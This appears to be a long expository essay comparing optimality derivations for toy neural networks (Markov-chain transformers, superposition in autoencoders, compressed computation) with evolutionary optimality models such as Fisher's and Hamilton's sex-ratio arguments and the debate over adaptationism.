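Language models learn to predict the next word. The simplest version of that task uses a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) proved that the loss of a single-layer transformer trained on such sequences can have bad local minima as well as global ones, depending on the data and the architecture.

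One task is to predict the next symbol in a chain of 0s and 1s that switches from 0 to 1 with probability $s$ and from 1 to 0 with probability $t$. The network outputs a probability for the next symbol, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. No predictor can do better than the true switching probabilities, so a network that outputs them is at a global minimum. A much cruder solution is to output the long-run frequencies of 0 and 1 regardless of the current symbol.

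If $s = t = 0.8$, the global minimum has a loss of 0.500 and the crude solution has a loss of 0.693. The losses are the same if $s = t = 0.2$, since a chain that usually repeats itself is as predictable as one that usually switches. But the crude solution can be a local minimum at 0.8 and a saddle at 0.2.

The difference comes from weight tying, the common practice of using the same vectors to read symbols in and to score them as outputs. Let the symbol 1 have the vector $a$ and the symbol 0 the zero vector. Most transformers add a layer's input to its output, so a copy of the current symbol's vector reaches the end of the network. Ignoring the other layers for a moment, the network's log-odds that the next symbol is 1 are

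$$b + (a\cdot a)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the current symbol and $b$ is a constant. At $a = 0$, the network has the crude solution. Because $a\cdot a$ is never negative, any small change to $a$ makes the network expect repetition. To leading order, this changes the loss by $-(a\cdot a)$ times the covariance of neighboring symbols, which is proportional to $1 - s - t$.

If $s + t$ is below 1, neighboring symbols tend to be equal, so predicting repetition lowers the loss and training can escape the crude solution. If $s + t$ is above 1, they tend to differ, and every small change to $a$ raises the loss. The attention and feed-forward layers could reverse the sign only with large weights. When their weights are all near zero, their effect is too small, so the crude solution is a local minimum of the whole network's loss.

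Without weight tying, the output uses a separate vector $a'$, and $a'\cdot a$ can have either sign. The crude solution is then a saddle whenever $s + t$ differs from 1. So weight tying, which saves parameters, can create a local minimum on one kind of data and not on another that is equally predictable. The attention layer matters little here because the best prediction depends only on the current symbol. Attention becomes necessary when the next symbol depends on several earlier ones. Makkuva and colleagues study such higher-order chains, as well as deeper networks, but describe problems that remain open.

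## How much does the derived optimum depend on the loss and the data?

Weight tying can trap training at the crude solution to the Markov task, but it doesn't change the lowest loss the network can reach. Changing the loss or the data, however, can move the global minimum. The autoencoder with two features and one dimension is small enough that we can work out the effects of several such changes on paper, one at a time.

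### A penalty on large weights

Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. This has roughly the same effect as adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose both features have importance 1 and every stored feature has a vector of length 1. Dropping a feature leaves one nonzero weight, while the antipodal pair has two, so the losses become

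$$L_{\text{drop}} = \frac p3 - \frac{p^2}{4} + \lambda, \qquad L_{\text{pair}} = \frac{p^2}{3} + 2\lambda.$$

The pair has the lower loss when

$$\lambda < \frac p3 - \frac{7p^2}{12}.$$

With no penalty, this is the earlier condition that $p$ is below $4/7$. With a penalty, $p$ can also be too low, because the benefit of storing a second feature shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$ while the penalty stays the same. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the pair is better only when $p$ is between 0.032 and 0.540. Below about 0.031, the best of these options is to store neither feature. The right-hand side never exceeds $1/21$, so when $\lambda$ is above about 0.048, the pair is worse at every level of sparsity.

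The vectors can also shrink, which lowers the penalty. For rare features, the best squared length in an antipodal pair is about $1 - 3\lambda/(2p)$. This reaches zero at $p = 3\lambda/2$, or 0.015 in the example, so shrinking halves the cutoff but doesn't remove it. Greater sparsity always made sharing more favorable in the network without a penalty, but with the penalty it does so only up to a point, after which the network stores nothing. Because the penalty affects superposition so directly, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses weight decay to set the amount of superposition in its experiments.

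### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

The exponent in the loss can matter even more, as a dispute about computing with shared neurons shows. The toy autoencoder only stores features, but a layer may also have to compute something new from each of them. Shi and colleagues review a result that, for certain families of sparse yes-or-no tasks, computing the answers takes a wider layer than storing them.

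In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built a small network to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. It has 100 inputs, each nonzero with probability 0.01 and otherwise between $-1$ and 1, and should output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs to directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads from this space and adds its output back to it, and the transposed matrix then reads out the answers. The space already contains $x_i$, so it seems the neurons only need to supply the 100 ReLUs.

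An obvious solution gives 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignores the rest. An ignored function has an average squared error of $1/6$ when its input is active, so the average over all 100 is $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network did better and treated all 100 inputs nearly alike. For an input of 1, it output about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues suspected that this solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

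In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to the random matrix. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but any two typically overlap by about 0.03. Reading the inputs back therefore gives $x - Mx$ instead of $x$, where $M$ is a matrix of small off-diagonal entries. To produce the right answers, the neurons have to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. The second term, which mixes the inputs linearly, was not an intended part of the task.

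Bhagat and colleagues then trained an equivalent network directly on this target, which let them vary $M$. With $M = 0$, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. Making $M$ a random matrix restored the advantage, which grew with the size of the entries up to a standard deviation of about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it without, its loss went straight back to the baseline, which suggests that the mixing does more than help training find a good way to compute the ReLUs. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions with the largest eigenvalues of $M$. A network built by hand from $M$ alone also beat the baseline but didn't match the trained one, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained.

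### Why squared error gives no reason to share

A short calculation shows why the advantage disappears. Unlike the toy autoencoder, this network has its ReLUs in the hidden layer, so there is no ReLU at the output to remove interference. Suppose the network has no biases and only input $j$ is active, with a value of 1. The output is then a combination of 50 fixed vectors, one for each neuron. The outputs for all 100 inputs, placed side by side, therefore form a matrix $Y$ of rank at most 50. If every output were correct, $Y$ would be the $100\times100$ identity matrix. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the squared distance between $Y$ and the identity is at least 50. The baseline reaches exactly 50, so no sharing of neurons can beat it on these inputs.

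Sharing can at best match the baseline. Suppose every active output is the same fraction $s$ of its correct value. The squared errors at the other 99 outputs then sum to at least $s^2$ on average, by the argument that limited interference in the Persian rug. Adding the active output's own error of $(1-s)^2$ gives a total of at least $(1-s)^2 + s^2$. This bound is lowest at $s = 1/2$, where it equals the baseline's average of $1/2$.

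Raising the errors to the fourth power breaks the tie. The baseline still averages $1/2$, because half its errors are 0 and half are 1. If a shared solution could spread its interference perfectly evenly over the other outputs, its loss would be

$$(1-s)^4 + \frac{s^4}{99}.$$

The minimum is at $s \approx 0.82$, where the loss is about 1/90 of the baseline's. The same happens to some degree at every exponent above 2, because higher powers penalize one large error more than many small ones with the same sum of squares.

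Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested several loss exponents. (Heimersheim is also an author of the two earlier papers.) They removed the path that had caused the mixing, set $p = 0.02$, and measured how unevenly the error was spread over the 100 features by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. With squared error this ratio was 0.999. It would be 1 if half the features had no error and the others had equal errors. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so the error was about the same for every feature.

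In the network trained on fourth powers, active outputs were about 0.81 of their correct value, close to the calculated 0.82. Its loss was about 28 times lower than the baseline's, not the expected 90 times. The loss probably differs from the expected value because real overlaps are uneven and an average of two inputs are active at once.

In this network, each feature has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. A feature has weights of about 0.34 into the neurons of its code and slightly negative weights into the rest. To check that the code identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations caused by one feature onto the neurons of another. The largest output was then always the second feature's.

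The choice of codes matters little, provided that artificial codes are adjusted to overlap as little as possible. A simplified network with the trained codes and only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, and one with adjusted artificial codes of five neurons had 1.12 times. Without the adjustment, the artificial codes gave 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's loss.

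The 50-neuron layer can compute approximate versions of all 100 functions, but minimizing squared error doesn't favor that solution. Fourth-power loss isn't a better model of real training, since language models usually train on the logarithmic loss used in the Markov task, which none of these experiments tests.

### Counting only the active features

The losses so far count errors at every output, including the many that should be zero. If the loss instead counts only errors at the outputs of active features, interference at inactive outputs doesn't increase it, and superposition can lower the loss even in a linear network.

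For example, 100 features can be represented by vectors of length 1 in evenly spaced directions in a plane. When one feature is active alone, its own output is exactly right, so a loss that counts only that output is zero. That output is also the largest of the 100, which is enough to identify the active feature, but the outputs of its two neighbors are 99.8% as large. Ordinary squared error rules out this arrangement, because if the active feature has a value of 1, the errors in the other 99 outputs add up to a loss of 49, while dropping the feature would add a loss of only 1.

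In an informal experiment posted online, two researchers trained a linear network of this size on a harder version of the task. The loss counted one target feature per example, and other features could be active at up to a tenth of the target's maximum value. The network gave every feature a direction. For 31 of the 100 features, the correct output was the largest when that feature was active alone. It was easy to get more than 50 such features when no other features were active during training.

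The rule that linear networks don't benefit from superposition therefore assumes a loss over all outputs. This is reasonable if later layers need information about which features are absent. A network that outputs dozens of false features alongside the right one solves a much easier problem than the toy autoencoder does.

### Features that occur together

The features are also independent in the toy data, but real features rarely are. Let $q$ be the probability that both features in the two-feature case are active on the same input, and suppose their values are independent on such inputs. The antipodal pair makes errors only on these inputs, so its loss is $q/3$ when both importances are 1. The aligned solution, $W = [1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2]$, averages the two features and has a loss of $p/3 - q/4$.

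| The two features are active | Antipodal pair | Drop one | Average both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | $0$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/3$ |
| Independently | $p^2/3$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ |
| Always together | $p/3$ | $p/3 - p^2/4$ | $p/12$ |

If the two features occur together at least as often as independent ones would, averaging them is never worse than dropping one, and the antipodal pair beats both when $q/p$ is below $4/7$. The ratio $q/p$ is the probability that one feature is active given that the other is. For independent features it equals $p$, so the original threshold looked like a condition on sparsity alone. Two features that always occur together have $q/p = 1$, so they shouldn't form an antipodal pair, however rare they are.

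Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. They correlated features by making them active on the same inputs, and anticorrelated them by allowing only one of a set to be active at a time. With four features in two dimensions, two correlated features got perpendicular vectors, while two anticorrelated features got opposite vectors. In both cases, the features that shared a line were rarely active together. A larger network stored two correlated sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The vectors within each set were nearly perpendicular, so almost all the interference was between sets.

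Two dimensions are too few to do this with three correlated pairs. When $p$ was below about 0.05, the six vectors formed a hexagon with correlated features side by side. As $p$ increased, each pair in turn collapsed into a single direction, as in the averaging solution. All three had collapsed by about $p = 0.25$, and above 0.5 the network came close to principal component analysis.

### When interference helps

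In the averaging solution, each output gets half its value from the other feature through interference. If the two features always have equal values, both outputs are exactly right. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that interference can contribute to exact outputs with any number of features. If the data vary in at most $m$ directions, the best linear autoencoder makes no error, and interference supplies a fraction $1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2$ of the variation in feature $i$.

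Real data only approximate this, so Prieto and colleagues trained the ReLU autoencoder on Wikipedia text. The features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each feature is 1 if its word appears in a passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs.

With 200 hidden dimensions, words with related meanings had similar vectors, which formed clusters. The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. The vector for "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to the vector for "December", so a passage containing both words got a higher output for "Christmas". If a passage listed all the months, their contributions to the output for "Christmas" nearly canceled.

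When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, it recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The ReLU still had a role, because together with a negative bias it kept the output for "Beatles" near zero when those surrounding words appeared without it.

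Which mechanism dominates depends on the width of the hidden layer. Prieto and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on 12 artificial features with correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the feature vectors formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed antipodal pairs, which require at least six dimensions to fit 12 features. With 12, each feature had its own dimension.

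Weight decay favors the correlated arrangement. A ReLU can filter out interference only if the vectors have length about 1, so $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is roughly the number of stored features. The best linear solution has $\lVert W\rVert^2 = m$. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, this is up to 50 times smaller. In the text experiment, the clusters faded as the hidden layer grew to 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay.

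Clusters of related words don't show that a network stores each word accurately. Words for which the network recovered less than 30% of the variance were still close to others with related meanings. Prieto and colleagues don't have a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, so these results are less complete than those for independent features.

### Sharing and shape

The link between sparsity and sharing holds under most of these changes, but sparsity alone is not enough for sharing to lower the loss. In the 50-neuron network, sharing did not reduce the squared error for rare features. Sharing lowers the loss when interference adds little to it, for example because the output has a ReLU and features rarely occur together, or when correlations make interference useful. Results about how many features fit in a layer also depend on their assumptions. Shi and colleagues point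 out that bounds that seem to conflict often assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors.

The particular shapes depend much more on the data. Elhage and colleagues got a hexagon from three correlated pairs but not from six independent features. Unrelated causes can also produce the same shape. A network trained to add numbers modulo 113 arranges them in circles because it calculates with their sines and cosines, even though no two numbers are correlated in its data.

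Prieto and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the directions for those sines and cosines in the number vectors and replacing the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with averages. Accuracy fell only from 100% to 94%. When they instead removed just the sine and cosine directions, it fell to 3%. So to explain a circle found in a trained network, you would also have to check whether neighboring features on the circle occur together in the data.

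## How do biologists explain traits by optimality, and when do such explanations fail?

Biologists also calculate the best solution to a problem and compare it with what they observe, and they have argued for decades about what a match proves. Sex ratios are a simple first example because the calculations need little more than counting.

### Fisher's argument for equal investment

Most species produce about as many sons as daughters. One male can often fertilize many females, so a population with fewer males could grow faster. This makes the even ratio hard to explain if selection favors whatever is best for the population. In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained it using only the number of grandchildren each parent has.

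Suppose a generation has 100 males and 300 females, who together have 1,200 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males average 12 children each and the females 4. A mother of one son and three daughters can expect 24 grandchildren, but a mother of four sons can expect 48. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads and males become more common. Once there are 200 of each sex, sons and daughters both average 6 children, and a mother of four children can expect 24 grandchildren whatever their sexes.

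More generally, Hamilton (1967) states in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* that the sex ratio is in equilibrium when the whole population devotes equal total effort to sons and to daughters. If a son takes twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, equal effort produces one son for every two daughters. Each son then has, on average, twice as many children as each daughter, so a unit of effort yields the same number of grandchildren either way.

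Sober (2000), in *What Is Evolutionary Theory?*, presents Fisher's model as an if-then statement. It assumes, among other things, that mating is random and that parents differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. The model shows what follows from these assumptions, but not how often real populations meet them. Hamilton credits Fisher with the first explanation of the equal sex ratio, but Sober describes earlier attempts. Darwin suggested an explanation in 1871 and withdrew it in 1874, and in 1884 Carl Düsing published a mathematical model that went further than Darwin's explanation. According to Sober, Fisher's new idea was parental expenditure.

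### Hamilton's prediction for local competition

Fisher's argument also assumes that males compete for mates across the whole population. Hamilton worked out what happens when they compete only with their neighbors. In his model, $k$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs on an isolated host, such as a fly pupa. The offspring mate with one another, each female once, and the mated females then leave to find new hosts. A mother's sons compete for a limited number of mates, so an extra son is less valuable to her.

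Suppose one mother has a fraction $x$ of sons and the other $k-1$ mothers have a fraction $y$. Measured in units of one brood, her success is her number of daughters plus the number of females that her sons fertilize:

$$(1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(k-1)y}\,\big[(1-x)+(k-1)(1-y)\big].$$

At equilibrium, no mother can gain by departing slightly from what the others do. Setting the derivative with respect to $x$ to zero at $x=y$ gives

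$$-1-\frac1k+\frac{(k-1)(1-y)}{k\,y}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y=\frac{k-1}{2k}.$$

With two mothers, the best fraction of sons is $1/4$. Suppose each has 20 offspring and the other mother has 5 sons. A mother with 5 sons then scores 15 for her daughters and 15 for the females her sons fertilize, a total of 30. With 10 sons her total would be 26.7, and with 2 it would be 27.4. As the number of mothers grows, the best fraction approaches Fisher's $1/2$. With a single mother it is zero, which Hamilton interprets as just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters.

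Hamilton called his analysis approximate. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, derived the equilibrium more carefully for ordinary inheritance and for species like wasps, whose sons develop from unfertilized eggs. For wasps, inbreeding lowers the best fraction of sons with two mothers from $1/4$ to $3/14$.

The observations Hamilton collected agree with the direction of the prediction. A typical brood of the wasp *Melittobia acasta*, in which brothers mate with their sisters, has one male and 46 females. Two species from the bark beetle family also differ in the predicted direction. In *Poecilips gedeanus*, which mates before leaving the host, 21 of 196 beetles counted were male. In *Carposinus perakensis*, which probably mates after the female has flown to a new tree, 26 of 58 young adults were male.

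### The parts of an optimality model

*Optimization Theory in Evolution* (Maynard Smith, 1978) sets out what optimality models assume, and *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (Parker and Maynard Smith, 1990) returns to the subject. A model needs a set of possible strategies, here every fraction of sons from 0 to 1, and constraints, such as a fixed brood size. It also needs a quantity that selection maximizes, usually a stand-in for fitness that is easier to count, such as daughters plus matings by sons. Maynard Smith added that offspring must resemble their parents closely enough for the best strategy to spread, an assumption that modelers often leave unstated.

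Optimizing a different quantity can change the predicted trait. In many species, males carry a Y chromosome and pass it only to their sons, so daughters don't help a gene on it spread. Hamilton calculated the best fraction of sons for such a gene when $k$ mothers share a host and found $(k-1)/k$, twice the best fraction for the mother.

If mating is random across the whole population, a Y chromosome that makes its carriers father only sons keeps spreading until there are no females left. Hamilton's calculation starts with one such male in 1,000 and gives every mated female two offspring. The expected number of females is below one by the 15th generation. Selection maximizes the spread of the chromosome here, and the population dies out as a result.

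### Why the path can be left out

*Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) uses Fisher's argument to describe a kind of explanation that leaves out most of the history. A historical account of why a population has equal numbers of males and females would start from some earlier ratio and follow the births and deaths that changed it. Fisher's argument instead shows that a population with too few males and one with too many would both move to the same ratio. If the population would have reached that ratio anyway, the actual path adds little to our understanding of why it did.

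The explanation therefore works only if many starting points lead to the outcome and the real one is among them. Showing that a state is an equilibrium is not enough, since a pencil balanced on its tip is also in equilibrium but falls at the slightest push. If there are several stable outcomes, we need some history to explain why the system reached one rather than another. And if parents don't differ in any heritable way, the sex ratio stays where it is, however far it is from equal.

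For networks, the condition concerns the path of training as well as the height of the loss. The linear autoencoder nearly meets this condition, because every critical point except the best one is a saddle. The attention layer that Cui and colleagues analyzed does not meet the condition in general, because it has a positional and a semantic minimum, and the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. When they do, knowing which minimum is lower explains only part of the result.

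An equilibrium also explains only the properties it determines. At Fisher's ratio, a mother with five sons does as well as one with five daughters, so the argument doesn't explain why a particular mother has five sons. Likewise, the loss of a linear autoencoder does not determine what each hidden neuron does.

Philosophers disagree about whether optimality explanations are causal. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, argues that many optimality models are too idealized to represent the actual causes accurately, while Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, fits them into a broadly causal account.

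### Spandrels

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the everyday use of optimality reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They complained that biologists divided organisms into separate traits, made up a purpose for each, and accepted it because it sounded plausible. When a proposed purpose turned out to be wrong, biologists proposed another instead of asking whether the trait had a purpose at all.

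The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice. A round dome on four arches always leaves such spaces, and the artists used what was there, although their mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin also argued that even if *Tyrannosaurus* used its tiny front legs for something, that use would not explain why they were tiny, because their size could be a side effect of how the head and hind legs grew. In their view, inherited body plans and patterns of development can restrict evolution so much that the constraints are more interesting than the selection acting within them.

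Trained networks have similar by-products. Shi and colleagues' review describes neurons that respond to several features even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. This overlap comes from the random starting weights, although it looks like a way to cope with too few neurons. The same explanation can also be right for one network and wrong for another, since co-occurrence explains the circle of months in the previous section but not the circles of numbers.

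Maynard Smith held that testing an optimality model tests its particular assumptions about strategies, fitness and heredity, not whether organisms are optimal in general. He thought a biologist who finds a mismatch between prediction and observation should revise those assumptions. This is a reasonable way to learn about a trait, but if every mismatch leads to a revision, no observation can count against optimality.

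### Making optimality a testable claim

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, think that observations can count against it. They separate three claims about a trait:

- Natural selection played some role in its evolution.
- Natural selection was an important cause of its evolution.
- Natural selection is sufficient to explain it, and the trait is locally optimal, meaning the best of the alternatives open to that population.

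Selection acts on a gene that raises fitness by 0.001% in a breeding population of 1,000, but so weakly that the gene's fate depends almost entirely on chance. In this case, only the claim that selection plays a role is true. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the view that, for most traits above the molecular level, selection is sufficient to explain the trait and the trait is optimal. They add that if this view were untestable, the rival view that several forces matter would be untestable too, because non-adaptive stories are just as easy to make up.

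Heterozygote advantage shows that a trait can strongly affect fitness without being optimal in most individuals. People with two copies of the sickle-cell variant have a serious blood disease, while those with one copy have some protection against malaria. If, for illustration, fitness were 0.9 with no copy, 1 with one and 0.1 with two, selection would hold the variant at 10% of all copies of the gene, where the two versions of the gene have equal average fitness. Only 18% of babies would then have one copy, the fittest genotype, while 81% would have none and 1% would have two.

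Selection is an important cause here, yet fewer than one baby in five has the best phenotype. That phenotype can't spread to everyone because it requires exactly one copy of the allele, and parents with one copy don't always have children with one copy. If everyone in a generation had one copy, a quarter of their children would have none and a quarter would have two. The children's average fitness would be 0.75, lower than the 0.91 at equilibrium.

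One can still call the equilibrium an optimum if the rules of inheritance count as a constraint, because no other frequency of the gene gives a higher average fitness under random mating. Orzack and Sober would not allow this for a claim about the trait itself. They accept constraints that apply to all the individuals in a study, such as a wasp's need to fly, but they count genetic obstacles that stop the best available trait from spreading as evidence against optimality.

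### Two tests on wasps

Orzack and Sober argue that a test of optimality has to compare numbers, not just trends. When different authors judged the same wasp data by eye, one book reported that the data met the predictions "with incredible precision," while another author saw "a great deal of scatter." The test also has to compare individuals with the prediction. Suppose a model predicts that every mother should have 25% sons. If half the mothers have no sons and the other half have 50%, the average matches the prediction exactly, but no individual mother does.

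Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of tests and found only two sets of studies that met both requirements. The successful one studied females of the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the predicted and observed mixes of these behaviors did not differ significantly (a chi-square of 0.608 with one degree of freedom, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 44% of the time). The mix was also similar across individual females. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. A non-significant difference is weak evidence when the sample is small, and Orzack and Sober warn that studying too few individuals biases the test towards optimality.

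The other set of studies tested sex ratios in 12 strains of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. One analysis calculated the rank correlation between the optimal sex ratios and those that females produced in groups of different sizes. A rank correlation measures only whether the ratios come in the right order, and a perfect match would give 1. In all 12 strains, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation lay entirely below 0.95. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but some fitted the predictions better than others. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection was important but that the data do not support optimality.

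Whether the model passes depends partly on the choice of test. Hamilton's model predicts no sons for a mother who is alone on a host. In a standard goodness-of-fit test, a single son from such a mother makes the error infinite, so the model would fail even though Hamilton never expected mothers to produce exactly zero sons. Orzack and Sober have no general solution and ask researchers to state which tests they use.

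*Nasonia* also shows how a failed prediction can lead to a new constraint in the model. In experiments with five females per patch, Shuker (2004) found that the sex ratio of a female's offspring did not depend on whether she had mated with a brother or an unrelated male, although theory predicts a difference. He suggests that females can't recognize relatives and calls this a rare example of maladaptive sex allocation. One could instead add this inability to the model as a constraint and call the behavior optimal. Orzack and Sober accept such a revision only if independent evidence supports the constraint and all individuals fit the new prediction equally well.

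They hoped that 40 or 50 suitable studies would settle the question of adaptationism. According to *Optimality Explanations*, few if any biologists use optimality models for that purpose. The requirements for a suitable study are still useful for judging a claim about a single trait.

### From organisms to networks

In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience*, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2021) argue that training a network on a task resembles the way selection shapes a brain under constraints, so the shared task can help explain why both have similar mechanisms. Naomi Saphra (2023) is more cautious in *Interpretability Creationism*, arguing that researchers who study only the finished network, and not its training, are like biologists who try to explain organisms without evolution.

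The parts of an optimality model correspond to parts of the toy autoencoder:

| Part of the model | Hamilton's wasps | Toy autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Possible strategies | Fractions of sons from 0 to 1 | Values of the weights $W$ and biases $b$ |
| Quantity | Daughters plus matings by sons, maximized | Expected loss, minimized |
| Constraints | Brood size, one mating per female, no mating away from the host | $m$ hidden dimensions, one matrix for reading in and out |
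| Process of change | Inheritance and selection | Gradient descent from random weights |

Orzack and Sober's distinction between constraints applies here. The width of the hidden layer limits every network in an experiment, so it belongs in the calculation of the optimum. Getting stuck at a local minimum during training is evidence that the weights are not optimal. Adding "reachable by gradient descent" to the constraints would make the claim of optimality almost empty.

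Their test could also be applied to neural networks by comparing each network's trained weights with the calculated values and setting the acceptable error in advance. By this standard, the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues are only a qualitative test. The diagrams also show averages, which can hide differences between networks, just as an average sex ratio can hide differences between mothers.

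Researchers know the training loss of a network exactly, because they wrote it, whereas biologists have to guess which countable quantity best represents fitness. Researchers can still leave out part of the loss by mistake, such as the weight penalty in Kunin and colleagues' case, but they can find the missing term in the code. The advantage is smaller for a real language model. Researchers know its loss, but to rewrite that loss as a toy problem, they have to infer the features, importances and frequencies from the network and its data.

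A training run also follows one set of weights, while selection acts on a population of competing variants. Gradient descent calculates which small change lowers the loss fastest, whereas mutations arise without regard to their effect on fitness. Training has no parents and offspring, so nothing in it corresponds directly to heterozygote advantage. Networks trained from different random weights don't compete with each other, so they are more like separate populations than individuals in one population.

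The loss of one network doesn't depend on the weights of any other, so finding the loss-optimal solution is an ordinary minimization. A wasp's best sex ratio, however, depends on what the other mothers on the host do. Hamilton's answer is the ratio at which no single mother gains by changing, which is not the best ratio for the group. If two mothers each had only one son among 20 offspring, and those sons could fertilize all the daughters, the mothers would produce 38 mated daughters between them, compared with 30 at Hamilton's ratio. But either mother could then do better by having more sons.

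## Does training bring networks to the derived optimum?

Even a correct derivation of the loss-optimal weights can fail to explain a trained network in three ways. Training may stop well above the minimum loss, as when it gets stuck at the crude solution to the Markov task. The network may come close to the minimum with weights that have a different structure. For example, the large autoencoders that Cowsik and colleagues trained matched the loss of the Hadamard construction but had none of its patterns. Or the weights may have the predicted structure for a reason unrelated to the minimum.

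Comparing a trained network's loss with the derived minimum shows whether training stopped above it, and comparing the weights shows whether the network has a different structure from the derived one. To find out whether the minimum explains a structure, researchers have to change something, such as the width of the hidden layer, and check whether the structure changes as the derivation predicts.

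### When a low loss settles the structure

With two equally important features and one dimension, dropping a feature costs more than storing an antipodal pair by a factor of

$$\frac{L_{\text{drop}}}{L_{\text{pair}}} = \frac{p/3 - p^2/4}{p^2/3} = \frac1p - \frac34.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this factor is 9.25. A network could end training with twice the pair's loss, and you could still be sure that it hadn't dropped a feature. At $p = 0.55$ the factor is only 1.07, so a network with a loss 10% above the minimum could have either structure. (Better lengths and biases change each loss by a few percent, which matters at $p = 0.55$ but not at $p = 0.1$.)

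Let $L^*$ be the minimum loss and $L'$ the lowest loss of any weights that lack the structure in question. The margin is $L' - L^*$. If a trained network's loss is above the minimum by less than the margin, the network must have the structure, whichever solution training found. Because $L'$ depends on all possible weights without the structure, comparing only a few candidates can overestimate the margin.

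In a network with many features, the total loss limits how many of them can depart from the optimum, but it doesn't show whether any particular feature does. Suppose 400 features share 200 dimensions in pairs, and a pair can be faulty only by losing one of its features. At $p = 0.1$, each faulty pair adds 8.25 times the loss of a good one, so if the total loss is 10% above the minimum, at most two of the 200 pairs are faulty. At $p = 0.55$, all of them could be faulty with the same 10% excess.

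### Failed runs

Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent has trouble moving between solutions with different geometries, so it often ends at one that isn't optimal. Two hidden dimensions were much harder than three, so for five features in two dimensions they kept only the best of several runs. Plotting the worse runs as well showed the separate loss curves of the pentagon and the pairs.

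When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of correlated features, a few runs merged the two features of a pair into one direction. The researchers call this an optimization failure at that sparsity, but the same merging is optimal when the features are active more often. Someone who saw only the merged weights couldn't tell whether training had failed or had reached the optimum.

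In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) counted how often training produces the structure they analyzed. They studied recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden vector from each step to the next. The network has to output the input it received $k$ steps earlier, so it must also remember every input since then. An input from $s$ steps ago lies along its own direction $w_s$ in the hidden layer, and the network reads its output along a direction $w_y$. Past inputs therefore compete for the hidden layer's dimensions, as features do.

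If the output has a ReLU and inputs are rare, the loss is approximately proportional to

$$\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(w_y\cdot w_k) - 1\big)^2 + \sum_{s\neq k}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_y\cdot w_s)^2.$$

The best arrangement makes $w_y \cdot w_k$ equal to 1 and all the other products zero or negative. The ReLU then removes the interference, as it does in an antipodal pair. In networks with a ReLU inside the recurrence, the vectors can be almost anywhere. In networks without one, each step multiplies the hidden vector by the same matrix, so the vectors have to follow a spiral.

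Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each type, with two hidden dimensions, in each of 12 combinations of delay and sparsity. They set simple criteria for the expected geometry and counted the networks that met them:

| Network | Expected geometry | Networks that met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Vectors shrink and turn by less than 180° over the delay | 11–31% |
| ReLU at the output only | Vectors shrink and turn by more than 180° | 21–54% |
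| ReLU at the output and in the recurrence | Only $w_k$ has a clearly positive product with $w_y$ | 8–31% |

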